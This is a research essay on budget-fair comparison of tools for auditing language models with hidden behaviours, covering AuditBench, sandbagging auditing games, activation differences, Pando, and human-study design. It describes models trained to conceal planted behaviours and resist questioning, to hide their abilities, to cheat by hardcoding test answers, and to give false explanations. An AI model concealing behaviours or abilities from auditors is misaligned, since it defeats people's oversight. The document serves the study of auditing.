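The five white-box configurations were SAEs, activation oracles, the logit lens and two kinds of steering. The logit lens translates activations from a middle layer into the words the model rates most likely at that point. Steering adds a fixed vector to the activations to push the model's replies towards a trait such as honesty. The effect of these tools depended on how the target model was trained. On document-trained models with SFT, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On conversation-trained models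 with SFT, the rate stayed at about 34%. On KTO models, the tools scored below the default agent, by 3.5 points on document-trained models and 3.8 points on conversation-trained ones.

The scaffolded tools' lead also came mostly from the document-trained models. Scaffolded text completion found the behaviour in 86.6% of runs on document-trained models with SFT and 82.6% of runs on those with KTO. On conversation-trained models with KTO, no tool beat the default agent by more than 2.1 points.

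White-box tools can still make a large difference in individual cases. One planted behaviour is scepticism about AI regulation, which appears only when a conversation turns to specific legislation. On the document-trained model with SFT, the default agent found it in 1 of 16 runs. SAE features about AI governance and criticism of government led the agent to ask about AI policy, and it succeeded in 8 of 16. It succeeded in 14 runs with an activation oracle, and in 15 with either scaffolded prefilling or scaffolded text completion. A difference of one run in 16 is too small to rank these last three tools, so an auditor choosing among them for this model would want to know how much time and compute each one used.

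### What each configuration spent outside the limit

The appendices of the AuditBench paper describe much of the work that the 25,000 tokens exclude, but they give few totals.

| Configuration | Work outside the limit | Unreported |
|---|---|---|
| Default chat | The target's replies | Number and length of replies |
| Unaided prefilling, user sampling or text completion | The target's output | Number and length of outputs |
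| Scaffolded versions of the same three | For each call, Claude Haiku 4.5 writes 20 or 100 inputs, and the target answers each with up to 128 tokens | Calls per run, tokens the helper writes |
| Petri | About 318 earlier conversations with each target, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as auditor and Claude Sonnet 4 as judge | Tokens and dollars |
| Steering (two configurations) | A second reply of up to 100 tokens to each message, and a few runs to compute the vector | Number of messages |
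| Logit lens | Activations from 50 prompts, translated into words | Processor time |
| SAE | Activations from 50 prompts, two rounds of filtering by Claude Haiku 4.5, and training and labelling the SAE | Filtering tokens, training compute |
| Activation oracle | Activations from 50 prompts, five questions to the oracle at every token, and training the oracle | Number of questions, processor time |

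In the scaffolded tools, Claude Haiku 4.5 is both the investigator and the helper, but only the text it writes as the investigator counts towards the limit. If each input takes 60 tokens to write, a call for 100 inputs adds 6,000 uncounted tokens, and four such calls let the model write nearly twice the limit. The target's replies to one such call can add another 12,800 tokens.

Some of the scaffolded tools' lead may therefore come from a larger budget. The paper doesn't include a budget-matched baseline in which the default agent can write as many extra tokens as the helper. The extra tokens probably don't explain the whole lead, though. In two thirds of the runs that offered the unaided text completion tool, agents never called it, even though they had enough tokens to do so and a prompt can be as short as the word "Dear".

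Petri is further evidence that uncounted work doesn't guarantee success. The team ran each of 106 starting scenarios three times, for up to 15 turns, though the repeats and turn limit appear only in an appendix. That makes up to 4,770 turns per target, or about 300 for each of the 16 runs that shared the results. The agent given summaries of the 50 most suspicious conversations succeeded in 30.9% of runs, fewer than the default agent. Most of Petri's standard scenarios concern high-stakes sabotage, which has little to do with the planted behaviours.

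For the SAE and the oracle, training is the largest use of compute that the limits leave out. The AuditBench paper gives no training figure for its SAE, a public one from Goodfire. By the formula for collecting activations, running a 70-billion-weight model takes about 77 H100-hours per billion tokens of text, and training the SAE itself adds to that. Karvonen and colleagues report 90 H200-hours for training the oracle.

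To compare the oracle with a scaffolded tool, we can roughly estimate the oracle's compute per run. If each of the 50 prompts is 40 tokens long and each question to the oracle takes 100 tokens, including the answer, then asking five questions at every token takes 10,000 questions, or 1 million tokens through a model the size of the target. If one set of answers serves all 16 runs on a target, each run's share is 62,500 tokens. Training takes about three times as much compute per token as running the model, so training the oracle on 65 million tokens takes as much compute as running it on 195 million. Divided among 896 runs, that adds about 218,000 tokens to each, for a total of about 280,000 per run.

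If each input and its reply total 250 tokens, a scaffolded call for 100 inputs puts 25,000 tokens through the target. The oracle then uses as much compute per run as 11 such calls, not counting the helper model. Sheshadri and colleagues mention in their announcement that agents often call even a good tool only 5 to 10 times. The scaffolded tool would use less compute than the oracle at 5 calls and more at 20. If all of the oracle's training were counted toward a single audit, the oracle would use as much compute as 7,800 calls.

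AuditBench's ranking holds for agents that write equal amounts of text, but the order under equal total compute is unknown. The gap most likely to shrink is between the scaffolded tools and the default agent, because the default agent uses the least compute that the limit doesn't count and would gain the most from an equal total. The gap between scaffolded and white-box tools is harder to predict, because extra compute may not make an SAE's output more useful.

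Later tools tested on AuditBench can use even more resources outside the limit. *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trains a small set of added weights that makes a fine-tuned model describe what it has learned. With this adapter, the AuditBench agent succeeded in 59% of runs, compared with 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best white-box tool. The team trained it on 598 fine-tuned models with known behaviours, from six categories. They acknowledge that this takes a lot of resources upfront, but point out that the finished adapter takes few to apply to many models. Its lead may be smaller than it looks, because scaffolded text completion reaches 58.0% in AuditBench's corrected results.

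### The tool-to-agent gap

A tool can produce good evidence without making the agent more successful, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. They measured the evidence separately from the agent in two ways. In one test, a model read all of a tool's output at once and made ten guesses at the planted behaviour. In the other, a judge who knew the planted behaviour decided whether each piece of output would point an investigator towards it. Some tools did well on these tests but helped little or not at all when an agent had to use them.

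The token budget explains part of the gap. Tool outputs don't count towards the 25,000 tokens, but everything the agent writes in response to them does. An agent that follows up three false leads from a long, noisy output therefore has fewer tokens left for its own questions. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the target about a third as often as default agents. Half of these agents used their questions to test ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation, which default agents almost never raised.

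With Petri's summaries, agents found some behaviours much more often and others much less often. They found a model's habit of deferring to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but its concern for animal welfare in only 37, down from 60. The summaries supplied useful evidence but also drew agents away from questions that would have worked. Honesty steering caused a similar problem, because steered models often confessed to faults they didn't have. Agents with that tool succeeded in only 22.3% of runs.

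Filtering and scaffolding both reduce the agent's work by giving some of it to another model. The SAE tool starts with the 50 strongest features at every token, which would be 100,000 labels for 50 prompts of 40 tokens. Claude Haiku 4.5 first removes features about grammar and formatting, then discards positions where the remaining features have no common theme. The agent has far less to read, but only because Haiku reads the labels instead, and Haiku's tokens aren't counted. Under a limit on total tokens, the filter would have to save the agent more tokens than it uses to be worthwhile.

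A larger budget would not fix every failure. One model cheats on programming tasks by writing the expected test answers into its code. The SAE found features about the input and output formats of programming contests, but agents responded with generic questions about puzzles and coding and never tested for the cheating. In another case, agents had summaries from Petri describing a model that grew more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, and they mistook this for sycophancy.

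The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also reports that activation oracles give agents no clear gains, and calls making such tools more useful to agents an open challenge. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may need less scaffolding. If so, part of the gap is due to Claude Haiku 4.5's limited capability rather than the tools.

### Targets trained to resist questioning

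The adversarial training may also make the comparison unfair, because it makes questioning harder without directly hindering tools that read activations. The team used questions and prefills to get confessions from a version of Claude Sonnet playing the target, then used the resulting conversations to train the targets not to confess. Black-box tools would probably need more queries to achieve the same success, while white-box tools would probably work as well as before.

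In the forum discussion of the announcement by Sheshadri and colleagues, one commenter had expected the comparison to be slightly unfair to black-box techniques. The commenter noted that white-box tools mostly failed to win even with this apparent advantage, and considered that a significant point against using them for audits. Another participant agreed, but mainly about the best current tools, because researchers have tried only a small part of what either approach could include.

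This is a good reply to the claim that the benchmark is biased against white-box tools, but the advantage it relies on may be small. White-box tools did worse on KTO models too. *NLA verbalizations on AuditBench Llama 70B* reports a similar effect for a tool that describes activations in words. KTO almost completely prevented a model from guessing the behaviour from the tool's output alone, but it had little effect on whether individual outputs contained strong evidence of the behaviour. An investigator would have had to pick that evidence out from everything else.

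Black-box tools were not all equally handicapped either. The training attacks included prefills, but not user sampling or text completion. Text completion also resembles the format of the invented documents, which probably helps explain its success on document-trained models. The handicap was also weak for some behaviours. The team's explanation, relayed in the same discussion, is that the default agent scores as high as it does partly because the training failed on some quirks, partly because allowing ten guesses sets a low bar, and partly because a model has trouble hiding a quirk from unfamiliar inputs.

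The conversation-trained KTO models are the hardest targets in AuditBench, with an average success rate of 22.2% across tools. On these models, the default agent does about as well as the best tool and requires the least work that the limit doesn't count, so it would be a sensible choice under any of these budgets.

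## Giving human analysts equal time

When the investigators are people instead of agents, researchers can run an *equal-hours study*, which compares tools by the hours analysts spend with them. Researchers can either give analysts a fixed amount of time and measure their success, or set a goal and measure how long analysts take to reach it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses both kinds of human performance data. For one set of tasks, people were timed as they worked towards a target score. For another, they had eight hours to score as highly as they could.

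### Fixing the time

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) gave 18 people two hours each to look for faults in a model that judges whether two questions mean the same thing. Six people worked unaided, six received a short list of language abilities to test, such as handling negation, and six received the list plus software that generates test sentences from templates. On average, the groups found 2.2, 5.5 and 6.2 faults worth fixing. Most of the gain therefore came from the list, which takes minutes to read. With six people per group, the software's extra 0.7 faults could easily be chance. However, its users also had to learn it within the two hours, so a longer study might have favoured it more.

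An audit for a single hidden behaviour either succeeds or fails, unlike a search for faults, where people can keep finding more. If the time limit is so long that nearly everyone succeeds, a ceiling effect hides the benefit of a tool that halves the work. If the limit is so short that almost nobody succeeds, even a useful tool appears to make no difference. *Understanding AI from the Inside* defines the "debugging utility" of an explanation as the chance that people fix an error with it minus the chance that they fix it without it. This definition doesn't account for time, so the same explanation can score differently after one hour and after ten.

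A short time limit may have affected the results of *Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025). The study randomly assigned 80 people to design a chatbot with or without a chart of its likely traits, computed from the model's activations. The chart did not change how often people revised their designs, but they had only ten minutes to chat with the bot, which left little time for revisions. Reading the first chart did not use any of those ten minutes, because the clock started when they entered the chat. The chart did increase trust in the chatbot, but that does not show it helped people find the chatbot's flaws.

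### Fixing the goal

In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) recorded how long people took to use an explanation. Participants read rules that supposedly explained a machine's advice on food or medicine for aliens, then answered questions about them. They did a tutorial and practice questions before the timed part, and the instructions put accuracy first and speed second. The analysis included 367 of the 900 recruits; most of the others had failed the practice questions. Adding newly defined concepts to the rules slowed correct answers by up to about 20 seconds but had no significant effect on accuracy, so measuring accuracy alone would have missed the slowdown.

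Even a good explanation takes time to read. *Fool Me Once?* (2024) reports that people in a test of medical decision support took 36.0 seconds per case without an explanation and 43.1 seconds with text and visual explanations combined.

An audit is harder to time than a quiz because nothing tells the analyst that the search is over. An analyst might write down the right behaviour at hour 8 and keep testing that guess until hour 20. If a referee confirms the guess at hour 8, the study leaves out twelve hours of checking that a real audit would need. The referee also has to cap the number of guesses, or analysts could find the answer by repeated guessing.

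### Analysts who never finish

Some analysts may never reach the goal, and averaging only the times of those who do can be misleading. *SkillLens* (2026), which tests a tool for diagnosing and improving the skills of AI agents, reports median times of 26 minutes with the tool and 32 minutes with a baseline. Nine of the ten people in each group finished, and the medians leave out the two who didn't. *Beyond the Traceback* (2026) also gives repair times only for people who fixed the programming error. Kwa and colleagues point out that counting only successful attempts makes tasks look shorter than they are, especially long tasks that many people fail.

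The bias can reverse a comparison when one tool leaves more people stuck. Suppose twelve analysts each have up to 40 hours to find a hidden behaviour, and six of them have an SAE.

| Group | Hours to success | No success |
|---|---|---|
| Questioning alone | 12, 20, 24, 28, 36 | One still searching at hour 40 |
| Questioning plus SAE | 10, 15, 30 | One fell ill at hour 20, two still searching at hour 40 |

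The successful analysts took an average of 24 hours by questioning alone and 18.3 hours with the SAE. The second average excludes the half of SAE users who did not succeed, so the apparent time saving may be misleading.

Their times are *censored*, which means that researchers know only that success would have taken longer than the time observed. A *survival curve* uses this partial information. In medicine it tracks the share of patients still alive, and here it tracks the share of analysts still without an answer. *Survival Analysis Part I* explains the standard way to estimate it, the Kaplan–Meier method. Each time somebody succeeds, the estimate $S$ changes as follows:

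$$S(t_j) = S(t_{j-1})\left(1 - \frac{d_j}{n_j}\right)$$

Here $n_j$ is the number of analysts still searching just before time $t_j$, and $d_j$ is the number who succeed at that time. The curve starts at 1. For the SAE group, the steps are:

| Hour | Still searching just before | Successes | Share without an answer afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 1 | 1 × 5/6 = 0.83 |
| 15 | 5 | 1 | 0.83 × 4/5 = 0.67 |
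| 30 | 3 | 1 | 0.67 × 2/3 = 0.44 |

The analyst who fell ill is counted as still searching at hours 10 and 15 but not at hour 30, so the estimated chance of success within 40 hours is 56%. Treating the illness as a failure would give 50%, and excluding the analyst would give 60%. Questioning alone succeeds 83% of the time.

*Restricted mean survival time* (Royston and Parmar, 2013) describes summarizing such curves by the area under each one up to a chosen time. In this example, that area is the average number of hours an analyst searches before succeeding or reaching the limit. The average is 26.7 hours for questioning alone and 28.6 hours with the SAE, so the SAE's apparent time saving disappears. With only six analysts per group, though, a difference of this size could be due to chance.

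The Kaplan–Meier method assumes that people who drop out would have done about as well as those who continue. That is reasonable when someone leaves because of illness, but not when someone gives up because the SAE's features make no sense. Researchers should count the person who gives up as unsuccessful for the full time limit. Pay can also make people quit. Kwa and colleagues found that their payment rules encouraged people to guess quickly or give up, then move on to tasks where they expected to earn more.

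Some researchers summarize the curves as a single ratio of the rates at which people succeed. *Online and Interactive Bayesian Inference Debugging* (2025) reports that people using its debugging tool found their first issue at 7 to 11 times the rate of people without it on individual tasks, and at 30 times the rate when all tasks were pooled. It also warns that some groups had few successes. A single ratio is a good summary only if the tool's advantage stays about the same throughout, which would not be the case for an SAE whose users spend five hours reading labels before they can test anything.

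A longer time limit leaves fewer censored times because more people finish. *PLIERS* (2019), a guide to involving users in programming language design, describes allowing enough time that anyone who hadn't finished would probably not have finished with much more. A shorter limit can hide part of a tool's benefit. In *Visual Notations in Container Orchestrations* (2022), about half of the control group ran out of time on two tasks. The researchers recorded the limit as those people's time, so the real difference between the groups may have been larger.

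### When the clock runs

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an auditing game that the UK AI Security Institute ran with partners. A team of three or four people had to work out which of five models were concealing their abilities. The team had 40 person-hours for a trial game, then 160 for the first phase of the final game and 80 for the second. These limits did not include time the team spent preparing and testing its methods before it received the models. The team could not reliably tell which models were concealing abilities.

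Starting the clock when analysts receive the models is realistic for an outside auditor with temporary access, but it favours methods that need little from the target model. Analysts can write questions and collect labelled examples for a probe in advance. They can't train an SAE until they have the target's activations, so the training counts towards the limit. The team didn't use SAEs during the game because training them takes a lot of time and effort. Researchers who compare tools under this rule should also record preparation hours, even if they don't count towards the limit.

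Studies also differ on whether the time limit includes learning to use the tool. Ribeiro and colleagues included instructions in their two hours. In *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026) gave five PhD students familiar with SAEs a tutorial and practice before the timed part, when the students spent 30 minutes exploring a model with an SAE that the researchers had already trained. The study had no comparison group because it was meant to test the tool's usability.

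The time an analyst spends learning a tool should count as setup and be divided across all the audits they do with it, including audits of different models. The skill remains useful when the developer replaces the model, even if the SAE does not.

Very short studies may mostly measure how long people take to read instructions. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 attempts at their tasks. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent 25% to 75% of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

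Waiting for a computation should count as working time unless the analyst is free to do something unrelated. An analyst who works for 20 hours and leaves three six-hour computations running overnight uses 20 analyst hours. If the analyst has to watch them, the total is 38. Researchers should also report how many days the audit took from start to finish.

Four people working for ten hours and one person working for 40 both use 40 analyst hours, but they may not get equally far. If each person needs five hours to learn the tool, the four have 20 hours left between them and the single analyst has 35. Four people also have to spend time coordinating. On the other hand, they are less likely to all get stuck on the same wrong idea. Suppose each has a 20% chance of success in ten hours and they work independently. The chance that at least one succeeds is

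$$1 - 0.8^4 \approx 59\%$$

One person working for 40 hours has the same chance only if the rate of success never drops. Someone who runs out of ideas after ten hours would do worse. A fair comparison therefore gives each tool to teams of the same size. It also counts each team as one result, because teammates share discoveries. The auditing game had one investigating team, so it can't show how much of the outcome was due to the methods and how much to the people.

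### Methods that work after the deadline

After the auditing game, the researchers tried more methods, including SAEs. This time they had no time limit and already knew the answers. Some methods looked promising, but Taylor and colleagues warn that such success is "not strong evidence that the blue team [the investigators] could have won".

Without a time limit, researchers can keep adjusting a method until it gives the right answer. Suppose a useless method has a 20% chance of appearing to work by luck. If researchers try ten independent versions, the chance that at least one appears to work is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. Investigators who don't already know the right answer can't tell which version to believe.

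Time spent on one method also leaves less for the others. In the last phase of the game, the team ran out of time before it had applied its new techniques to every model. Training an SAE would have helped only if the SAE was more useful than the work the team gave up to train it, and a test after the game can't show that. To find out, researchers would have to finalise the method, then have new analysts use it on unfamiliar models within the original time limit.

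### Converting hours to money

To compare a tool that uses many analyst hours with one that uses a lot of computing, researchers can convert both to money:

$$C = wh + pg + q$$

Here $w$ is the cost of an analyst hour, $h$ is the number of hours, $p$ is the price of a processor hour, $g$ is the number of processor hours, and $q$ covers other bills, such as queries and labels. In this invented example, both methods are equally likely to succeed:

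| | Questioning | Questioning plus SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst hours | 40 | 25 |
| Computing and other bills | \$200 | \$2,000 |
| Total at \$50 per analyst hour | \$2,200 | \$3,250 |
| Total at \$300 per analyst hour | \$12,200 | \$9,500 |

The SAE costs \$1,800 more in bills than questioning but saves 15 hours of analyst time, so it is cheaper overall when that time costs more than 1,800 / 15 = \$120 an hour. Questioning is therefore cheaper at \$50 an hour and the SAE at \$300.

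The analyst's hourly rate affects whether the SAE is cheaper only if the SAE's other costs fall within a certain range. If those costs were \$370, the earlier estimate for a single SAE with only the relevant features labelled, the SAE would be cheaper at any rate above about \$11 an hour. If they were \$12,500, with every label written and checked, it would be cheaper only above \$820 an hour.

The hourly figure should include everything the employer pays, not just the salary. If the analyst is the only person who can do some other urgent job, the value of that work may be a better measure of what their time costs. An analyst with a lower hourly rate can still cost more in total. In one software repair that Kwa and colleagues timed, a maintainer of the software needed 5 minutes and an outside contractor needed 81. At \$300 an hour for the maintainer and \$50 for the contractor, the repair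 would cost \$25 if the maintainer did it and \$67.50 if the contractor did. Kwa and colleagues also count the time people spent checking the repairs as part of the cost. An audit budget should likewise include the hours that other staff spend checking the analyst's findings.

### A protocol for human studies

A large human study is expensive. If the true success rates are 50% with one tool and 75% with another, researchers would need about 58 analysts in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. At 40 hours each, that is 4,640 hours, which would cost \$232,000 at \$50 an hour or about \$1.4 million at \$300. Researchers can manage with fewer people if each analyst tries both tools on different models, because differences in skill then matter less.

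A study comparing questioning alone with questioning plus an SAE could run as follows:

1. Before recruiting anyone, the researchers write down the rules for the clock, the definition of success and at least two time limits, such as 10 and 40 hours. A small pilot checks that the limits are neither too easy nor too hard.
2. Each analyst audits two models with different planted behaviours, one with each set of tools. The researchers randomly assign which model goes with which tools, and in what order.
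3. Everyone trains until they pass the same practice test for each set of tools. The researchers log these hours separately.
4. At hour 10, analysts submit up to three guesses and receive no feedback. They then continue until hour 40, or until they are confident enough to stop.
5. A cost log records hours worked, hours spent waiting, processor hours, paid queries, labels and help from other people. It also records the time of every guess and the reason each analyst stopped.
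6. A judge who doesn't know which tools an analyst used scores the guesses.
7. The researchers report success at both limits with its uncertainty, the survival curves, and the total cost at several hourly rates, both with and without setup.

Two time limits are necessary because a single one can give the wrong impression. In the twelve-analyst example, the SAE group is ahead at hour 15, with 33% successful against 17%, but behind at hour 40, with 56% against 83%. Checking the same people at both limits saves money, but someone who expects to have 40 hours may spend the first 10 reading features instead of testing guesses. If researchers can afford it, they should recruit a separate group for the 10-hour limit and tell its members from the start that they have only 10 hours.

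## How the size of the budget can change the winner

A tool's *success curve* gives the chance that an audit with it succeeds at each possible budget, in hours, queries, tokens or dollars. The *crossover budget* is where two tools' success curves cross and the better tool changes. A study that scores analysts at hour 10 and again at hour 40 measures two points on each tool's curve. If all analysts work under the same long limit, one study can provide the whole curve. It is one minus the survival curve, and shows the share of analysts who already have an answer.

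### A worked example

Suppose questioning a target model needs no setup and succeeds within $T$ hours with probability

$$A(T) = 0.5\,(1 - e^{-0.2T})$$

An SAE for the same model takes 10 hours to prepare. After that, questioning with the SAE's help succeeds with probability

$$B(T) = 0.8\,(1 - e^{-0.1(T-10)})$$

The first number in each formula is the largest share of hidden behaviours the method can find, however long the user works. It is 50% for questioning alone, perhaps because the other behaviours are too rare to turn up in replies, and 80% with the SAE. The number in the exponent sets how fast each method approaches its limit. The SAE user approaches it more slowly because reading lists of features takes time.

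| Hours | Questioning | With SAE, setup counted | With SAE, setup not counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16% | 0% | 15% |
| 10 | 43% | 0% | 51% |
| 15 | 48% | 31% | 62% |
| 20 | 49% | 51% | 69% |
| 40 | 50% | 76% | 79% |

To find the crossover without setup, write $u = e^{-0.1T}$ and set the two chances equal:

$$0.5(1-u^2) = 0.8(1-u) \;\Rightarrow\; 0.5(1+u) = 0.8 \;\Rightarrow\; u = 0.6,\quad T = -10\ln 0.6 \approx 5.1$$

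Counting the 10 hours of setup multiplies $u$ on the SAE's side by $e$, and the equation becomes

$$0.5u^2 - 0.8e\,u + 0.3 = 0 \;\Rightarrow\; u \approx 0.143,\quad T \approx 19.5$$

Questioning is better below 5.1 hours and the SAE is better above 19.5 hours, whether or not setup counts. Between those budgets, the winner depends on whether setup counts. At 15 hours, a researcher who counts it could correctly report that questioning wins by 48% to 31%, while one who leaves it out could correctly report that the SAE wins by 62% to 48%.

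If several audits share the setup, the crossover lies between these two values. When two audits use the SAE, 5 hours of setup count toward each, and the crossover drops to 13.8 hours. With four audits it is 10.4 hours, and with ten it is 7.8.

An experiment can rarely locate a crossover precisely, because the tools perform almost equally well near it. Researchers would need nearly 18,000 audits with each tool to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at 20 hours, compared with about 50 at 40 hours. But an auditor with 20 hours loses very little by picking the worse tool, so a rough estimate of the crossover is usually enough.

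### When the curves cannot cross

For some pairs of tools, the size of the budget doesn't change the winner. If only one tool needs setup, and the other has at least as high a maximum performance and approaches it at least as fast, the tool that needs setup never catches up.

If neither tool needs setup, two curves of this shape cross only if the tool with the lower ceiling starts faster. The starting speed is the ceiling multiplied by the rate in the exponent. Questioning starts at 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 per hour and the SAE at 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, so their curves cross. If better feature labels raised the SAE's rate to 0.125, both would start at 0.10 and the SAE would be ahead at every budget.

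A crossover is more likely when one tool needs setup, because the tool that is ready immediately always leads at first. The lead can also change twice. For example, a tool that needs setup and then quickly finds only the easy behaviours may overtake a slow but thorough method and later fall behind it again.

### The same problem in tuning models

Machine-learning researchers have run into this problem when comparing models that need tuning. In *Show Your Work* (2019), Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues tried 50 random settings for each of two text classifiers. Logistic regression, a simple method, had the higher expected accuracy with fewer than 10 tries, but a neural network overtook it with more. They also compared three ways of representing words. The simplest worked best for budgets under 2 hours, a larger pretrained one for budgets from about 6 hours to a day, and further training of that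 larger one for budgets such as 10 days.

Dodge and colleagues didn't need extra experiments to draw these curves. If $V$ is the score from one random try, the expected best score from $n$ tries is

$$\mathbb{E}[V^*_n] = \sum_v v\,\big(P(V \le v)^n - P(V < v)^n\big)$$

If an audit either succeeds or fails and runs are independent, the chance that at least one of $n$ runs succeeds is $1-(1-p)^n$, where $p$ is the chance that one run succeeds. In AuditBench, the default agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs, so two independent runs would have a 58.4% chance of at least one success, slightly more than the best scaffolded tool achieves in one run. The real figure would be lower because some targets are consistently easier than others. Someone would also have to recognize which run had the right answer.

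Curves estimated from a few dozen tries can still show the wrong winner. *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* (2021) compared several ways to estimate these curves. The unbiased estimator led to the wrong choice of model more often than biased estimators that vary less from sample to sample.

Tuning still changes rankings in much larger studies. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (Omi, Bae and colleagues, 2026) compared methods that learn to control robots and play games from recorded data. On 49 datasets, one method ranked below another under the published settings but above it after thorough tuning.

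### Activation differences against questioning

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, tested whether investigator agents could work out what a model's fine-tuning was about, at several query budgets. The 33 target models were fine-tuned from models with 1 to 32 billion weights. Twenty had learned false claims, such as bad advice on baking cakes, from invented documents. Six were trained on harmful advice, six were trained to play the word game Taboo, and one had picked up a preference for cats from training on sequences of numbers.

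The white-box tool in this study compares the model before and after fine-tuning. The team ran both versions on 10,000 samples of unrelated web text, subtracted one set of activations from the other at each of the first five tokens, and averaged the results. The agent then received two things:

- **Words linked to the difference.** The team inserted the averaged difference into a prompt that makes the model repeat a word, and recorded the words it rated most likely. For the cake model, "Culinary" was near the top.
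- **Steered replies.** The team added the difference to the model's activations while it answered 20 ordinary prompts, which exaggerates what the fine-tuning taught. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the cat model offered a "cozy cat coffee".

The black-box agent received ordinary replies to the same 20 prompts. Both agents used GPT-5 and could then question the models, with each interaction sending one prompt to both versions. Another model graded the agents' final descriptions from 1 to 5, where a 2 required roughly the right topic and a 4 required specific details.

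| Agent | Interactions allowed | Models with grade 2 or higher | Models with grade 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| With activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| With activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Black-box | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The agent with activation differences did better with no interactions than the black-box agent did with 50. More interactions generally raised the grades, but access to the differences raised them much more. If the two success curves cross, they do so beyond 50 interactions.

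### What an interaction budget leaves out

The interaction budget doesn't count the work of preparing the activation differences. Running two models on the first five tokens of 10,000 samples takes at least 100,000 tokens. If a prompt and its reply total 200 tokens, that equals 250 interactions.

Calibration takes more compute. Adding too little of the difference hardly changes the replies, and adding too much turns them into nonsense, so the procedure searches for a good strength. It tests 20 strengths at each token position and samples ten replies at each strength, or 1,000 replies for five positions. A language model judges whether the replies make sense. A separate search tries 30 strengths for the lists of words. The agent can also look up more stored replies from steered models without using any interactions.

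The agent with "0 interactions" relies on more than 1,000 replies from the models under study, while the black-box agent with 50 interactions gets 100. The difference in money is probably small, because the replies are short, the models are small by current standards, and nobody has to train an SAE. The activation differences would probably still win on a budget set in dollars, but might not on one set in replies. The study did not include a black-box agent with 1,000 prompts.

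The black-box agent also had restrictions that a human auditor might not have. It could not continue a conversation beyond one reply, and it had at most 15 turns. To use all 50 interactions, it had to send several prompts at once, without seeing the answer to one before writing the next.

The tool also requires the activations of an earlier version of the model. A developer usually has that version, but an outside auditor may not. On ten of the models, the agent did about as well when the team used the original model from before chat training instead of the version immediately before the fine-tuning.

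The bigger limitation is the choice of target models. Minder and colleagues warn that narrow fine-tuning makes these traces unusually easy to read. They attribute this to every training example sharing one topic, which teaches the model to represent that topic all the time, even on unrelated text. When they mixed in an equal amount of ordinary web text, no agent averaged above grade 2. Even a tenth as much web text weakened the traces considerably, although some models then learned the false claims less well. Ordinary chat training left little or no detectable trace.

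A success curve therefore shows how well a tool works on one kind of target. Activation differences could work much better than questioning on a narrowly trained model but be useless at any budget on a broadly trained one.

### The same ten queries for every tool

*Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) controls budgets more strictly. Every method gets the same queries and the same answers from the target model. A white-box method adds only what its tool computes from those queries, so the plain agent is a baseline with the same query budget.

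The benchmark has 720 versions of Gemma 2 2B, each trained to answer yes or no according to a hidden rule. In one of its three scenarios, the input lists ten facts about a car, such as its brand, price and condition, and the model's answer is whether to buy it. A simple rule might be to buy only used cars. Harder rules combine up to four of the ten facts.

The models also differ in how they were trained to explain their answers. One third had no such training. Another third learned to state the true rule, and the last third learned to give the right answer with a false reason, citing facts irrelevant to the rule.

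Each investigator sees ten randomly chosen inputs with the target model's answers. GPT-5.1 uses these, and any tool output, to write a rule. GPT-4.1 then applies the rule to the other 90 inputs, and the score is the share of the target's answers that GPT-4.1 predicts correctly. Guessing would score about 50%.

| Information added to the ten queries | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
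|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| Prefilling with "yes, because" or "no, because" | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Gradient attribution | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| SAE features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

Relevance patching is a form of gradient attribution that changes how the calculation passes backward through the network. It gave the best results except when the model explained itself truthfully. In that case, prompting the model for a reason worked better.

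The 90% confidence intervals are about two percentage points either way, but all the methods were tested on the same models and queries, so comparisons between them are more reliable than those intervals suggest.

Relevance patching helped more with identifying the relevant facts than with predicting answers. Without explanations, it scored 78.4% at naming the right facts, against 61.6% for the plain agent. An agent that knows price matters still has to work out the price at which the answer changes, and ten examples often aren't enough for that. Its lead in accuracy was about six points for rules with two or three facts. The lead was smaller for one-fact rules, which nearly every method solved, and for four-fact rules, which none solved well.

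Zhong and colleagues then repeated the comparison with 3, 5, 20 and 50 queries. With three queries, relevance patching led the plain agent by about 10 points when the model gave no explanation or a false one. With ten, it led by 4.7 and 3.7 points respectively. The gap kept narrowing as queries were added, but the ranking stayed the same at every budget tested. The winner did change depending on whether the model explained itself truthfully.

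Counting setup wouldn't change the winner either. The SAE features and circuit tracing rely on networks from Gemma Scope, which took a lot of compute to train, but these methods did no better than the plain agent even when that training wasn't counted. Relevance patching needs almost no setup.

A limit on compute could matter more. Calculating how the output depends on the input takes roughly as much compute as running the model, so ten queries with relevance patching use about as much compute as 20 without it. A comparison at equal compute would give relevance patching ten queries and the plain agent 20, which would probably shrink relevance patching's lead.

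### Why more queries leave less to gain

A result in information theory helps explain the shrinking lead. Let $D$ be the queries and answers an investigator has seen, $V$ any explanation from the model, and $W$ the output of a white-box tool. The investigator must predict the model's answer $Y$ to a new input $X$. If $\mathrm{Acc}^*$ is the accuracy of the best possible predictor, Zhong and colleagues prove that

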